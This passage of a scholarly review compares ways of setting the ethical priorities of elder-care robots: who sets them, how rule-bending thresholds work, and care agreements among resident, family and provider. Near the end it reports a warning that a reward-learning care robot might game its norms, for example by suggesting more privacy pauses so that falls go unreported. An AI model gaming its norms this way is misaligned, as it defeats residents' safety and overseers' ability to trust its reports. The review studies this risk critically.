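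More questions also mean more work for people who may tire easily. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a robot should behave while it fetched things in a kitchen. The participants watched videos and expressed preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it gave notifications. They did this in three ways:

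- A questionnaire took about four minutes.
- Comparing two options at a time would have taken 153 comparisons. People managed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and they found it exhausting.
- Commenting freely in speech or writing took about six minutes. A language model then turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a medium distance but staying further away when approaching from the side.

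Comparing ten values in pairs would take 45 questions, slightly more than these participants managed in half an hour. Free comments look much more practical. The participants generally approved of the rules the language model produced from their comments, and occupational therapists judged the rules safe. But the participants did not see a robot follow the rules, and the system does not adapt as people get used to the robot.

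Shankar and colleagues also explain why a simple ranking can go wrong. Someone may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a quiet robot to a talkative one, yet hate a robot that is both fast and quiet because it startles them. The same could happen with values. A resident might rank privacy above safety in general but want the opposite on the stairs.

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, allowed for this in nursing home interviews about a robot that would take residents to therapy. They asked people to pick the three most important of 14 values separately for each of the robot's six tasks. Their findings also highlight collaboration, which was not among the 14. Misselhorn's preliminary interviews might reveal such an omission, but once the list is fixed, a resident who cares about something else cannot add it.

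Some people also ask for too little. Misselhorn discusses adaptive preferences, which are preferences distorted by poverty, oppression or low expectations. An old person who feels useless, for example, may not believe that they deserve good treatment. She proposes discussing such preferences with people in focus groups or interviews instead of simply recording them. This works for drawing up the general list, but it does less for someone who answers the scenario questions alone. A widow who says each time that she doesn't want to bother anyone would get a robot that never calls for help.

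### When the profile and the moment disagree

A resident may rank health first when answering questions and then resent the third reminder the next day. Misselhorn's remedy is the override, which is a good safeguard when a robot is wrong about what someone wants, but it has two weaknesses.

Misselhorn says the avatar is for decisions that users cannot make themselves, but the override is least useful in those situations. A resident who has fainted, for example, cannot override anything, so the decision depends entirely on answers given in advance to questions about hypothetical falls.

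Some residents know that they will be stubborn in the morning and would like the robot to keep nagging them anyway, but they cannot arrange this in advance. Misselhorn describes the override as a way to correct decisions that do not match the user's profile, which might seem to allow it. But somebody would then have to judge whether a particular "go away" was a correction or a lapse, and if the robot judges, the resident no longer has the final say. An override that always works is safer, although it lets a resident's momentary irritation defeat an earlier, considered decision.

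It is harder to say what the robot should learn from an override. Misselhorn wants the profile to keep adjusting but does not say how quickly. Suppose each override moves the value weight for autonomy a tenth of the way towards 1. With the scores used earlier for the medication case, the robot gives another reminder at a weight of 0.60 and switches to logging the missed dose at about 0.63. A single "leave me alone" moves the weight from 0.60 to 0.64, so from then on the robot logs missed doses instead of repeating the reminder. The resident may never realise that the remark caused the change.

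A slower rate would prevent that but delay the robot's response to a real change of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this problem with 404 people who made kidney decisions in three to five sessions. They trained software to predict each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group (153 people) than for the most consistent one. Predictions for the least consistent group also clearly worsened over time in three of four tests.

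Other participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they really cared about. The software should follow their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. The study lasted only days, but someone might live with a care robot for years, and illness gives them far better reasons to change their mind over that time. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) lists adjustable monitoring among its requirements because people may need more monitoring as their condition progresses or after a health incident.

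Norman, a 69-year-old participant in the research for *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025), suggested that a robot should stop as soon as its user tells it to, then ask whether to change its routine or stop altogether. Under this approach, stopping the robot once would not change the value profile unless the resident agreed.

### Older people adjusting a real robot

In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues let 18 people aged 74 to 90 adjust a robot by talking to it while it worked. Almost none of them had experience with robots. The robot scratched their arm, fed them apple sauce and wiped their forearm with a dry cloth. They could tell it to move closer to the elbow, go faster or press harder, and it responded in under two seconds on average. It confirmed each change aloud, or asked a question if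 an instruction was unclear.

People managed this well, moving the scratching to the right place and making the feeding three to four times faster. Everyone preferred the version that replied aloud to one that made the same changes silently, although some found the confirmations unnecessary and one thought they might become annoying over time.

In a third version, the robot listened and paused but then carried on as before. People noticed at once that their instructions had no effect when it was scratching, but many believed they had succeeded when it was wiping their arm, and they rated their success about as highly as with the versions that worked. Wang and colleagues attributed this to an illusion of control, in which people assume that whatever follows their command is a result of it.

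This is a serious problem for ethics settings, whose effects are much harder to notice than a cloth on the arm. A resident who asks for fewer calls to the nurse may have to miss several doses before finding out whether anything has changed. This is another reason for the software to show what the robot would do at each setting.

The study shows that people in their eighties can direct a robot, but they adjusted how it touched and fed them, not how much their autonomy counted against their safety. FEAST, a feeding robot described in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), likewise turns users' spoken or written preferences into changes in how it behaves, not in how it weighs autonomy against safety. The notification preferences in Shankar and colleagues' study come closer to an ethics setting. So do the exercise reminders in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*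 (2025), which older people wanted to adjust on conversational software so that they would not feel monitored or pressured.

### Defaults, wording and help with the set-up

Residents who set the balance themselves still start from defaults that a designer chose. Wang and colleagues, for example, decided that "go slower" would halve their robot's speed unless the person was more specific. They also made the feeding slow on purpose so that people would want to change it, and people did. People tend to correct a default that annoys them at mealtimes, but a default about when to phone the nurse might go unnoticed for months, so it is likely to stay as the maker set it.

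Misselhorn's training period partly answers this worry because it makes residents choose instead of accepting a factory setting, but the designer still writes the scenarios and the options. Misselhorn admits that the process is somewhat cumbersome but counts the effort as an advantage. She also mentions a reviewer's point that people may judge a scenario differently when it is about themselves than when it is about others, which she treats as an open empirical question. For a care robot, always asking residents about themselves should avoid this problem.

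A daughter or care worker may also be reading the questions to the resident, since Misselhorn expects most users to lack the technical skill to set up the system alone. Few people would tell their daughter that they would rather risk a fall than have the robot ring her. The problem may grow if makers follow *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review that recommends quick controls that let caregivers set up and customise robots. That would save time, but it would give the controls to the people whose values Misselhorn wants to keep out.

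### The cost in privacy

A robot could infer a value profile from the resident's behavior instead of asking questions. This would spare the resident effort and might be more accurate, since people don't always live by the values they profess. Misselhorn objects that collecting the data might violate the values the profile is supposed to protect. For example, the robot would have to watch a resident for weeks to learn that they put privacy first, which it could avoid by asking them openly.

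Misselhorn's own design does not entirely avoid this problem, because the robot needs a constant supply of information about the resident's reactions to keep refining their profile. In 2019 she suggested that emotion-recognition software might eventually read residents' responses to the scenarios, which many people would find more intrusive than a questionnaire. The robot could be less intrusive if it learned only from explicit corrections and kept the profile inside the home. Misselhorn notes that some residents may decide not to connect their robot to the internet, but a robot without any outside connection could not tell a nurse about a missed dose of insulin.

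## The view that the care provider should tune the robot

Misselhorn does not intend her moral avatar for care homes, where one organisation may have to set up dozens of robots at once. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) designed their "ethically tunable" robot for this problem. They cite studies showing that people's ethical expectations differ from region to region and can change quickly, so no single robot suits every setting. Because writing and checking new rules for each care home would be slow and expensive, they keep the same rules and give the robot an adjustable character.

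In their earlier paper *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), Ramanayake and Nallur assign the robot's adjustment to the "person/organisation authorised to set up the robot". In a care home, that will usually be the provider. The phrase identifies who sets up the robot, but it doesn't establish whether they have any right to decide how much a resident's autonomy counts.

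### Bending a rule for someone else's benefit

Care workers sometimes break a rule to help someone, for instance by letting a frightened resident's visitor stay after hours. Researchers call this pro-social rule bending when it is deliberate and benefits someone else. Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021) studied it in *Immune Moral Models?* using a dilemma about COVID-19 vaccines. The rule reserved the vaccine for a high-risk group, but giving a few doses to social influencers might do more good overall. People's willingness to break the rule was related to how much those affected stood to gain or lose, in a way that neither strict rule-following nor utilitarianism fully explained.

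The researchers concluded that a machine should bend a rule only when the expected gain is large and the harm is small. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a study of what people would do with vaccines, which can't establish how a robot should handle a resident's pills.

*A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) presents some standard dilemmas for testing the idea in care. One is the medication case, and another concerns a resident who stays too long in the bathroom.

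### How the character moves the thresholds

In the medication case, the program first scores each action to decide whether to make an exception to its two written rules. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the scoring in a set of slides, *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*. For autonomy, following the resident's instructions scores highest, logging the missed dose scores above zero, and alerting a care worker scores the same as disobeying. Each reminder after the first lowers the autonomy score by more than the one before. The wellbeing score is lower when the medicine is more important or more doses have been missed, but another reminder always raises it by the same amount, even if the resident has ignored all the earlier ones.

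The program then looks up similar cases in a store of expert opinion. The 2023 version finds the three closest and weights the opinion in each by 1 divided by the case's distance from the present situation, up to a maximum weight of 5. One close case can therefore outweigh two more distant ones. If expert opinion favours bending the rule in one case at a distance of 0.2 and opposes it in two at 0.5, the result is 5 to 4 in favour.

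If the stored opinion contradicts the rules, the robot's character determines which the robot follows. The character consists of three numbers: a weight for autonomy, a weight for wellbeing, and an appetite for risk. Raising the weight for autonomy or wellbeing lets the robot bend a rule for a smaller gain in that value. Raising the appetite for risk lets it accept more risk.

Some made-up figures show how these work together. Suppose logging a missed painkiller scores 0.5 for autonomy and carries a risk of 0.3.

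| Character | Gain in autonomy needed | Risk allowed | May it log the dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy, high risk | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes, if the stored cases agree |
| High autonomy, low risk | 0.2 | 0.1 | No, too risky |
| Low autonomy, high risk | 0.7 | 0.6 | No, too little gain |

The stored cases must also support an action, whereas in the weighted sums discussed earlier, a high enough weight can always decide the outcome. A manager who sets autonomy to its maximum still won't get a robot that logs a missed dose of insulin, because the stored cases do not support doing so.

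Ramanayake and Nallur describe the design as inspired by virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it and holds that people become good partly by watching good people. The stored cases fit that description fairly well, but the three numbers fit it less well because a large appetite for risk is a temperament rather than a virtue.

### The resident in the bathroom

In the 2023 simulation, the same mechanism overrides a resident. A monitoring robot follows the resident around the house until the resident goes into the bathroom and tells it not to follow. Bathroom visits in the simulation last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. The question is when the robot should go in despite the instruction.

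The wellbeing score for staying outside is

W = 2 / (1 + e^(k(T − T₀))) − 1

where T is the time since the robot last saw the resident and T₀ is the average visit plus one standard deviation, or 15 minutes. The score is positive before T₀, zero at T₀ and negative afterwards. The number k sets how sharply it falls, and past emergencies increase it. Five minutes after T₀, the score is about −0.29 for a resident with no past emergencies and −0.95 for one who has had three.

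The formula also multiplies k by a health score between 0 and 1, which is 1 in the ordinary case. If 1 means good health, the robot becomes alarmed more slowly about a sick resident than about a healthy one, which is surely the wrong way round. Ramanayake and Nallur say they wrote these functions for the simulator and that a real robot would need better ones. Still, a manager who could see only the character settings could not notice a problem like this.

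They set the rule-bending robot's weights to 9 for wellbeing, 3 for autonomy and 3 for keeping the battery charged, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared it with a robot that always followed the rules and a utilitarian one. When the resident never came out, the rule-following robot waited outside forever and the utilitarian robot went in after more than two hours. The rule-bending robot went in about 21 minutes into the run, which could save a life.

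When the resident was fine but took 20 minutes in the bathroom, the rule-bending robot entered, while the other two stayed out. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that this violated the resident's autonomy for no gain. They count another run as a success, in which the resident had a history of emergencies and the robot entered much earlier. But that resident was in the bathroom for only the usual ten minutes, so this intrusion gained nothing either. One can defend it based on the information the robot had at the time, but the same defence applies to the run they call a failure.

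According to the paper's abstract, rule bending upholds autonomy better. The bathroom results suggest the opposite, since the rule-bending robot ignores the resident's instruction most readily. Privacy isn't one of the scored values. Walking in on someone in the bathroom scores −0.7 for autonomy, the same as disobeying any other instruction.

Whether bending a rule helps autonomy depends on what the rule says. In the bathroom case, the rule protects the resident's wishes, and the robot bends it to serve the resident's wellbeing. The rule in the medication case requires the robot to make a report, so bending it means not interfering with the resident. A provider that writes the rules as well as choosing the robot's character therefore decides what the robot does by default and which value it can serve only by making an exception.

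### Four characters and six situations

Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters in the medication case. Two gave autonomy a high weight, one with a very low appetite for risk and the other with a high appetite. The third was moderate on all three numbers, and the fourth gave wellbeing a high weight and had a high appetite for risk. Each robot dealt with a painkiller, a blood-pressure medicine and insulin, both when the resident had missed no earlier doses and when they had missed two.

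All four robots reported every missed dose of insulin, and all four reported the blood-pressure medicine after two missed doses, so the character made no difference in three of the six situations.

The wellbeing robot reported most readily, in every case except a first missed painkiller. The cautious autonomy robot kept giving reminders about a painkiller after two missed doses, just as it did after none, because every reminder had a fixed gain and so always looked worthwhile.

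In five of the six situations, the moderate robot behaved exactly like the cautious autonomy robot. After a first missed painkiller, the remaining situation, it behaved like the bold autonomy robot, which reminds again and then logs the dose. It never did what the wellbeing robot did in situations where the characters made a difference. A care home manager who chose "moderate" hoping for a midpoint between autonomy and wellbeing would get a robot that leans towards autonomy, at least in these six situations.

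The two ethicists rated the robots in light of each robot's character, rules and stored expert opinion, so they were partly judging whether it behaved as its settings implied. Ramanayake and Nallur read the scores as positive overall, but the criticisms are more informative. One ethicist found it unacceptable to keep asking the resident to take the medicine, which is the cautious robot's whole approach to painkillers.

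The other ethicist gave both autonomy robots only a neutral score for reporting two missed doses of blood-pressure medicine, although the rules and the expert both called for a report. This ethicist expected an autonomy robot to side with the resident, even against the expert. The researchers report that extreme traits did not lead to extreme behaviour, which would probably reassure a provider. But the ethicist has a point, because residents who are told that a home's robots put autonomy first will not expect a hidden expert to override that priority.

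All four characters drew on the same store of expert opinion, so their agreement over insulin isn't independent support for the verdict. Ramanayake and Nallur had one experienced care practitioner check the stored cases for the 2023 bathroom robot. Few people would dispute the verdict on insulin, but the one on blood-pressure tablets is much more contestable. A different expert might draw the line after four missed doses, or ask why the resident had stopped taking them.

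### What the authors have done since

Ramanayake's own list of publications contains nothing later than the 2024 paper. Besides the medication case, the undated slides mention a monitoring robot with three characters and one with seven characters for telepresence, which lets someone visit by video.

The slides also describe a study with care workers and older adults in which a hidden person controlled the robot. Trust rose significantly more for robots that bent rules than for the others. People were very satisfied with the explanations, although these had less effect on trust. The results are encouraging, but the slides don't report the number of participants or the effect size. Because a person controlled the robot, the study tested how people react to rule bending, not the software's judgement.

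The case for tuning also depends on whether stored cases from known situations can guide the robot properly in new ones. When the researchers tested this, performance improved as the store grew and became more varied, but cases from one dilemma carried over to another only to a limited extent. So a home whose residents face different problems would need an expert to judge a fresh set of cases. That may take less work than writing a new rulebook, but it takes much more than changing three numbers.

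### A building contains many residents

Under this proposal, the robot must fit the ethical needs of its environment, but residents of the same building can want different things. In interviews at a Swiss nursing home, Zhong and Schmiedel found that some residents were content for a robot to knock and come in, while another insisted that it ask permission first. One did not want to deal with a robot every day. Residents also wanted a say in which of the robot's services they used, for example, to get a reminder about therapy but not an escort to the room.

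Staff and residents differed over refusals too. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all wanted the robot to try to motivate a resident who refused therapy before it accepted the refusal. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice. The residents did not ask for this. Everyone agreed that the resident's decision should prevail in the end, so the disagreement was about how much the robot should try to persuade them first, which a provider's settings would control. The interviews included only five residents, all from one home, but a disagreement between any two of them is enough to show that a single character can't suit everyone there.

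The provider's staff may not agree either. Zhong and Schmiedel summarise a study by Kim and colleagues that gave two dilemmas to caregivers and medical staff. The groups reached similar decisions about an older adult who does not take medicine despite a robot's reminders, but they disagreed about a camera that watches for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about the person's dignity and thought the robot should stop filming when asked, whereas caregivers saw watching as part of their duty. A robot that learned from a caregiver's judgements might therefore enter the bathroom sooner than one that learned from a doctor's, even if both had the same character settings.

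### What the provider stands to gain

A provider also has its own interests, above all in avoiding blame and in covering the work with the staff it has. People seem to hold owners responsible for what robots do. *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people shifted blame for a robot's mistake onto its owner, but did not shift blame for a human worker's mistake onto the manager. A home that expects to be blamed has a strong reason to choose the character that reports everything.

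Staffing creates the opposite incentive. Somebody must respond to every report, while a log entry can wait, so the bold autonomy robot is also the cheapest to run. A short-staffed home could choose it for that reason and tell families that it respects residents' choices, which would be true of the setting but would conceal the home's motive. Nobody could tell from the three numbers whether the home chose the setting to respect residents or to save staff time.

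Describing a robot's exceptions as pro-social rule bending tends to hide the motives of whoever tunes it. In *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, Gill reviews research on why people break rules at work and sorts the explanations into four types, including pro-social, self-interested and corrupted rule breaking. The robot's program checks that an exception improves a resident's autonomy or wellbeing enough to meet a set threshold, but it cannot check why somebody chose that threshold.

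Cameron and colleagues argue that trust in a robot depends partly on trust in whoever deploys it, and that a robot's apparent kindness may reflect or mask the deployer's intentions. Their evidence is thin, consisting of a comparison of three experiments with an industrial robot arm and a focus group on care robots. The idea is still plausible, because a resident who already thinks the home cuts corners is unlikely to take a robot's silence about a missed tablet as a sign of respect.

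### What the provider knows

The best argument for letting the provider tune the robot is that it knows things residents and designers don't, such as how many staff are on duty at night and how long they take to reach a room. It also has legal duties towards residents that it can't delegate to the robot's settings. And it sees more cases than any one family does. In a home with 50 residents who each miss one dose a fortnight, staff deal with about 1,300 missed doses a year, while a resident's daughter might hear of 26.

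That experience is one-sided, though. A home will record a fall or a hospital admission and ask how it happened, but it has no incident form for a resident who gave in after the fourth reminder because it was easier than arguing. A provider that tunes its robots by what goes wrong will notice the harm from too little safety far more readily than the harm from too little autonomy, and it will probably drift towards caution without anyone intending it.

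A provider is well placed to decide who receives a report and how quickly they must respond, and to notice when the stored cases lead to bad advice. But it can learn little from rotas and past incidents about how much Mrs Jones minds being watched. Under this architecture, a home could store a different character for each resident rather than one for the whole building, since a character is only three numbers.

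That would partly meet the objection about differences between residents. A resident who set autonomy to its maximum would still have been reported after missing two doses of the blood-pressure tablets, because the stored expert opinion and the reporting rule both supported reporting. To change that, somebody would have to edit the stored cases or the rules, and under this proposal the provider controls both.

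## The view that resident, family and provider should agree the settings

The philosopher Tom Sorell and the bioethicist Heather Draper argue that the resident, the family and the provider should agree on the robot's behaviour before it arrives. Under Ramanayake and Nallur's proposal, by contrast, a provider can change the robot's character, rules and stored cases without asking the resident. Sorell and Draper developed their view in ACCOMPANY, a European research project that ran from 2011 to 2014. The project adapted Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, for frail older people who live alone and can still make their own decisions.

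### Six values, with autonomy first

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, name six values that a care robot should promote:

- Autonomy is being able to set one's own goals and choose how to pursue them.
- Independence is being able to carry out those choices without other people's permission, help or money.
- Enablement is having the means to achieve one's goals. In the project's later work it means regaining or acquiring everyday abilities.
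- Safety is being able to avoid pain and harm.
- Privacy is being able to act unobserved.
- Social connectedness is keeping in touch with the people one cares about, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to.

A resident who decides to have soup for lunch but needs someone to heat it has autonomy without independence.

Sorell and Draper think autonomy should normally take priority when the values conflict, because they hold that the norms of ordinary adult life still apply in old age unless something justifies an exception. If a middle-aged man depends on his daughter for meals and laundry, that doesn't entitle her to veto his choice of friends. Being forgetful or slow on one's feet doesn't justify an exception either, since plenty of younger people are both and are still allowed to make their own decisions.

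Sorell and Draper want a high threshold of harm before safety overrides a user's choice. They think a robot should refuse to drop its user off a balcony on request, partly because it can't tell whether the person is competent to make such a request. But most risks are much smaller. An older person may prefer a week of bruises to sitting still or using a walker, and a younger adult would be free to make that choice. Sorell and Draper would therefore let users disable the robot's prompts to use a walking frame. They also suggest that competent people may be entitled to decide what counts as an emergency.

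They also consider whether a resident's autonomy should count for less as carers give up more of their own lives. They are not persuaded and put the burden of proof on the carers. But they are considering only people with moderate physical disability and almost no cognitive impairment. That makes their position easier to defend, because the hard cases are those where one person's freedom requires large sacrifices from someone else.

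### The focus groups

The project tested this order of values in 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands, which Draper and Sorell (2016) report in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*. Of the 123 participants, 55 were older people, 30 were informal carers such as relatives and 38 were paid carers, according to Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*. They discussed four fictional people who live with a robot:

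- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that would heal better if she walked more. She ignores the robot's prompts and tells her nurse that she is moving about.
- Frank, 89, has one friend left to talk to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online forum, but he isn't keen.
- Nina, 70, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since a stroke. The robot won't help her until she says please.
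- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and uses the robot to play poker online. His family wants to reprogram it.

Participants tended to put autonomy above the other values, except that safety came first when there was a threat of serious harm. They preferred to persuade people rather than overrule them. Older participants looked for compromises in which everyone gave something up, while relatives relied on persuasion. Paid carers spoke of negotiation and were less willing to make concessions. If discussion failed, participants generally thought that the older person's wishes should prevail.

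Draper and Sorell doubted that a robot could persuade someone. A robot can keep repeating itself, but they point out that wearing someone down is closer to coercion than to changing their mind. This counts against Ramanayake and Nallur's cautious robot, which responds to every missed painkiller with another reminder.

What participants called persuasion could include deception. One suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that Frank would come across the forum as if by chance. Draper and Sorell note in their report for the project, *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (2014), that moral philosophers usually think deception undermines autonomy. The participants' respect for autonomy was therefore less firm than the main finding suggests.

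The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between their six values, so it is not surprising that nobody added a seventh. They admit that this almost certainly biased the results. They also chose not to count how many people held each view, so the findings can't show how large the majorities were.

### Louis, his falls and his poker

Louis is determined to stay in his own home. He can usually get up after a fall with the robot's help, but once he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law already bring him food and do his laundry. They took turns staying with him and found out that he plays online poker. They have taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. Now they want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls and to block the poker site. Louis replies that his money is his own business and that he doesn't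 want people rushing round every time he falls.

The predominant view in all the focus groups was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis objected. Most participants would first give him time to get up, and one Dutch carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Louis could choose whom the robot alerts and, within narrow limits, how soon, but he could not switch the alert off.

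This compromise gives both sides most of what they want. Louis falls about 52 times a year. If he can't get up within ten minutes on two of those occasions, the family gets two calls instead of 52, and the robot doesn't leave him on the floor for hours without calling anyone. But the groups did not agree on a number of minutes, and a real family could still disagree over whether to choose five or thirty.

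Opinions on the gambling were more divided. Many participants thought Louis could spend his money as he liked. Some avoided the conflict by comparing the robot to a nurse, who would not suggest a game of poker. They concluded that the robot shouldn't offer one either, and that Louis could find another way to gamble. Arguments from roles are weak here because participants picked whichever role suited their conclusion, treating the robot as a nurse when Louis wanted to gamble and as a servant when Nina was rude.

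Others suspected the family of protecting its inheritance. In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, another paper from the project, Jenkins and Draper (2015) are more sympathetic to relatives. They argue that a trivial interest, such as gambling for fun, should give way to a carer's interest in not inheriting debts. In Britain, though, a dead person's debts normally come out of the estate, so relatives usually stand to lose their inheritance rather than take on debts. Draper and Sorell mention a milder measure, limiting Louis's stakes to what he can afford. They doubt that the goodwill behind family care is compatible with stopping someone from spending what the family hopes to inherit.

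### What the agreement would contain

Some participants assumed that the people in the scenarios must have accepted certain terms before the robot came. Draper and Sorell had already had the same idea, and they turned it into a proposal:

1. The provider explains, ideally face to face, why it is offering the robot and what the robot can do.
2. The resident says which functions would be useful, and learns how to refuse them or stop cooperating with them later.
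3. The resident can normally veto the sharing of data with the provider, professional carers or relatives, or with particular people in those groups.
4. A trial period shows the resident what life with the robot is like. There may also be a trial removal, to show what life would be like without it.
5. If the resident repeatedly fails to keep to the agreement, the provider holds an interview about removing the robot. The resident sees the evidence and may decide to cooperate, ask for changes to the agreement or reconsider living alone.

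The vetoes fit what older participants wanted. Draper and colleagues report that these participants were mostly comfortable with doctors and nurses seeing the robot's data but divided about relatives. One saw no reason to tell Louis's daughters-in-law what his doctor already knew. Under an agreement, Louis could send his blood pressure readings to the doctor and only emergency alerts to the family. Draper and Sorell also think a nurse should not use the robot's records to check whether a patient is being honest unless the patient consents. Marie could therefore keep misleading her nurse about her walks, as patients without robots can.

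The proposal has two weak points. Draper and Sorell suggest that the options to refuse might start only after the trial, so that the resident first experiences everything the robot does. This is an odd way to introduce a robot that is supposed to put autonomy first, and the resident would at least need to be able to end the trial. Draper and Sorell also mention that the parties could agree on what counts as an emergency, but they think that much detail is unnecessary, even though Louis and his family are arguing about what counts as one.

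### Switching off monitoring and alerts

After the focus groups, Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed. They apply the participants' view of falls to medication too. A resident may want the robot to wait longer than carers would like before reporting missed doses, but it should raise the alarm if they become dangerous. Louis could therefore keep missed painkillers private, but the robot should tell someone if he missed his insulin.

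They are more willing to let residents switch off the general monitoring. As a compromise, they suggest allowing pauses that are short or at least clearly defined, for instance during a private conversation. Such a pause also limits how long a fall can go unnoticed. If Louis falls at the start of a one-hour pause, he waits an hour if the robot checks on him as soon as the pause ends, or an hour and ten minutes if it starts its usual ten-minute count at that point.

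A carer who mistreats a resident could force them to turn the monitoring off. Draper and Sorell reply that the resident might then be no worse off than without a robot. This may be too optimistic, because relatives who believe that a robot is monitoring the resident might visit less often. Draper and Sorell leave open whether protection against bad care outweighs the loss of privacy from monitoring that a resident cannot turn off.

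### Whether the robot may disobey

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) used the same focus groups to ask whether a service robot that supports older people's independent living can disobey a command. They concentrated on Marie, who has the robot fetch bottles of water although her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen with it, and on whether the robot should refuse.

Most older participants thought the user must stay in control, but some also thought that a person who had agreed to have the robot should cooperate with it, even when it seemed to nag. Participants worried that Marie would become dehydrated if neither she nor the robot gave way. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to fetch the drink.

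When a person's autonomy now conflicted with their independence later, participants generally favoured autonomy. But a robot that fetches every drink may leave Marie less able to fetch one herself, and so in need of more care. Independence came up only in the carers' groups, so the older participants may not have considered this risk.

Unlike Misselhorn's moral avatar, an agreement lets Marie arrange in advance for the robot to resist her. She could agree that each afternoon the robot will refuse her first request for a drink and offer to walk with her, but will fetch the drink if she asks again. The refusal then carries out her own earlier decision, and it is harmless because she only has to repeat the request. Draper and Sorell likewise argue that holding people to agreements they willingly made does not undermine their autonomy. They would allow the provider to take the robot away from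 someone who won't cooperate, but not to force that person. They also suggest an "ask-me-later" button, and would stop the project's tablet from showing a sad face when a user declines a prompt.

### Jiminy: settling conflicts by argument

A robot needs a way to decide what to do when two clauses of a signed agreement conflict. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) propose software for this in *Building Jiminy Cricket*. Each stakeholder supplies norms, which are rules about what should happen, and links them to values. The software builds arguments from the norms and the sensor data, and works out which arguments attack which. It then looks for the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and can counter every attack from outside. If there are several such sets, it uses a ranking of the values to choose between them.

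In their own example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and must decide whether to tell the police. The same method can be applied to Louis after a fall. The norms here are illustrative.

| Argument | Comes from | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Don't alert the family, because Louis decides who comes round | Louis | Autonomy | B |
| B. Alert the family, because Louis has fallen | Family | Safety | A and C |
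| C. Don't alert the family, because the robot needs consent to share data | Provider | Privacy | B |
| D. The family's rule doesn't apply, because Louis is getting up by himself | Louis | None | B |
| E. Louis has not moved for ten minutes | Sensors | None | D |

For the first ten minutes there is no argument E, so nothing attacks D. D defeats B, and A, C and D are accepted together. The robot stays silent, and the software doesn't need to rank any values.

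After ten minutes, E defeats D. Two sets of arguments can now stand, B with E and A with C and E, so the ranking of values matters. Suppose the parties put autonomy first, safety second and privacy third. Liao and colleagues describe two rules for comparing sets of values. With a simple ranking like this one, the "democratic" rule amounts to comparing the most important value on each side, and the "elitist" rule to comparing the least important. The robot therefore stays silent under the democratic rule, because autonomy outranks safety, but calls the family under the elitist rule, because safety outranks privacy.

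So even with autonomy ranked first, the result depends on a technical choice that few families would know about. Under the elitist rule, adding the provider's privacy argument as a second reason for silence has the strange effect of making the robot call. Without that argument, only autonomy would support silence, and silence would win under both rules.

The parties could avoid this by splitting safety in two, as the focus groups in effect did. They would rank protection from serious harm above autonomy, and protection from minor harm below it. If B appeals to serious harm once ten minutes have passed, the robot calls the family under both rules. The parties would still have to agree that ten minutes on the floor counts as serious harm.

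The 2018 paper takes the ranking of values as given. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply it, although users might set their own for systems that cannot do much damage. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that tries three methods in turn. It first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether their joint knowledge does. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in that context. Such rules would suit care quite well, because a doctor could prevail on insulin and Louis on visitors.

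Jiminy can also explain a decision by listing which arguments it accepted and which it rejected. But it chooses among positions people have already stated, so someone would have to think of a compromise like the ten-minute wait and write it into the norms.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on Jiminy. Alcaraz notes that such designs often handle uncertain consequences poorly and that people often have to write the norms by hand. He developed an algorithm to extract some of the reasoning automatically. He also warns of "norm avoidance", in which a machine that learns from rewards finds ways to game its norms. For example, if a care robot did not have to report falls during a privacy pause, it might learn to suggest more pauses.

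### Negotiation between ethical profiles

The computer scientist Paola Inverardi and her colleagues propose software that holds an ethical profile of its user, a record of that person's moral preferences, and applies it when dealing with other systems on the user's behalf. The law sets limits that the user's preferences cannot change. When two profiles conflict, the systems can negotiate.

Louis's software might propose an alert after thirty minutes, the family's software might propose an immediate one, and they could settle on ten minutes. This is closer to the compromises that the focus groups wanted. However, each profile would have to include how far its owner is willing to give way. A resident who always gives in to the family might well set the profile to do the same.

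### Bargaining power, pressure and time

An agreement protects a resident only if the resident can bear the consequences of refusing it. Draper and Sorell discuss people who put up with functions they dislike in order to keep the robot. They argue that this "falls short of coercion" if the robot's goals are reasonable and the person understood them in advance. They compare this arrangement to accepting a car on condition of giving the neighbours lifts.

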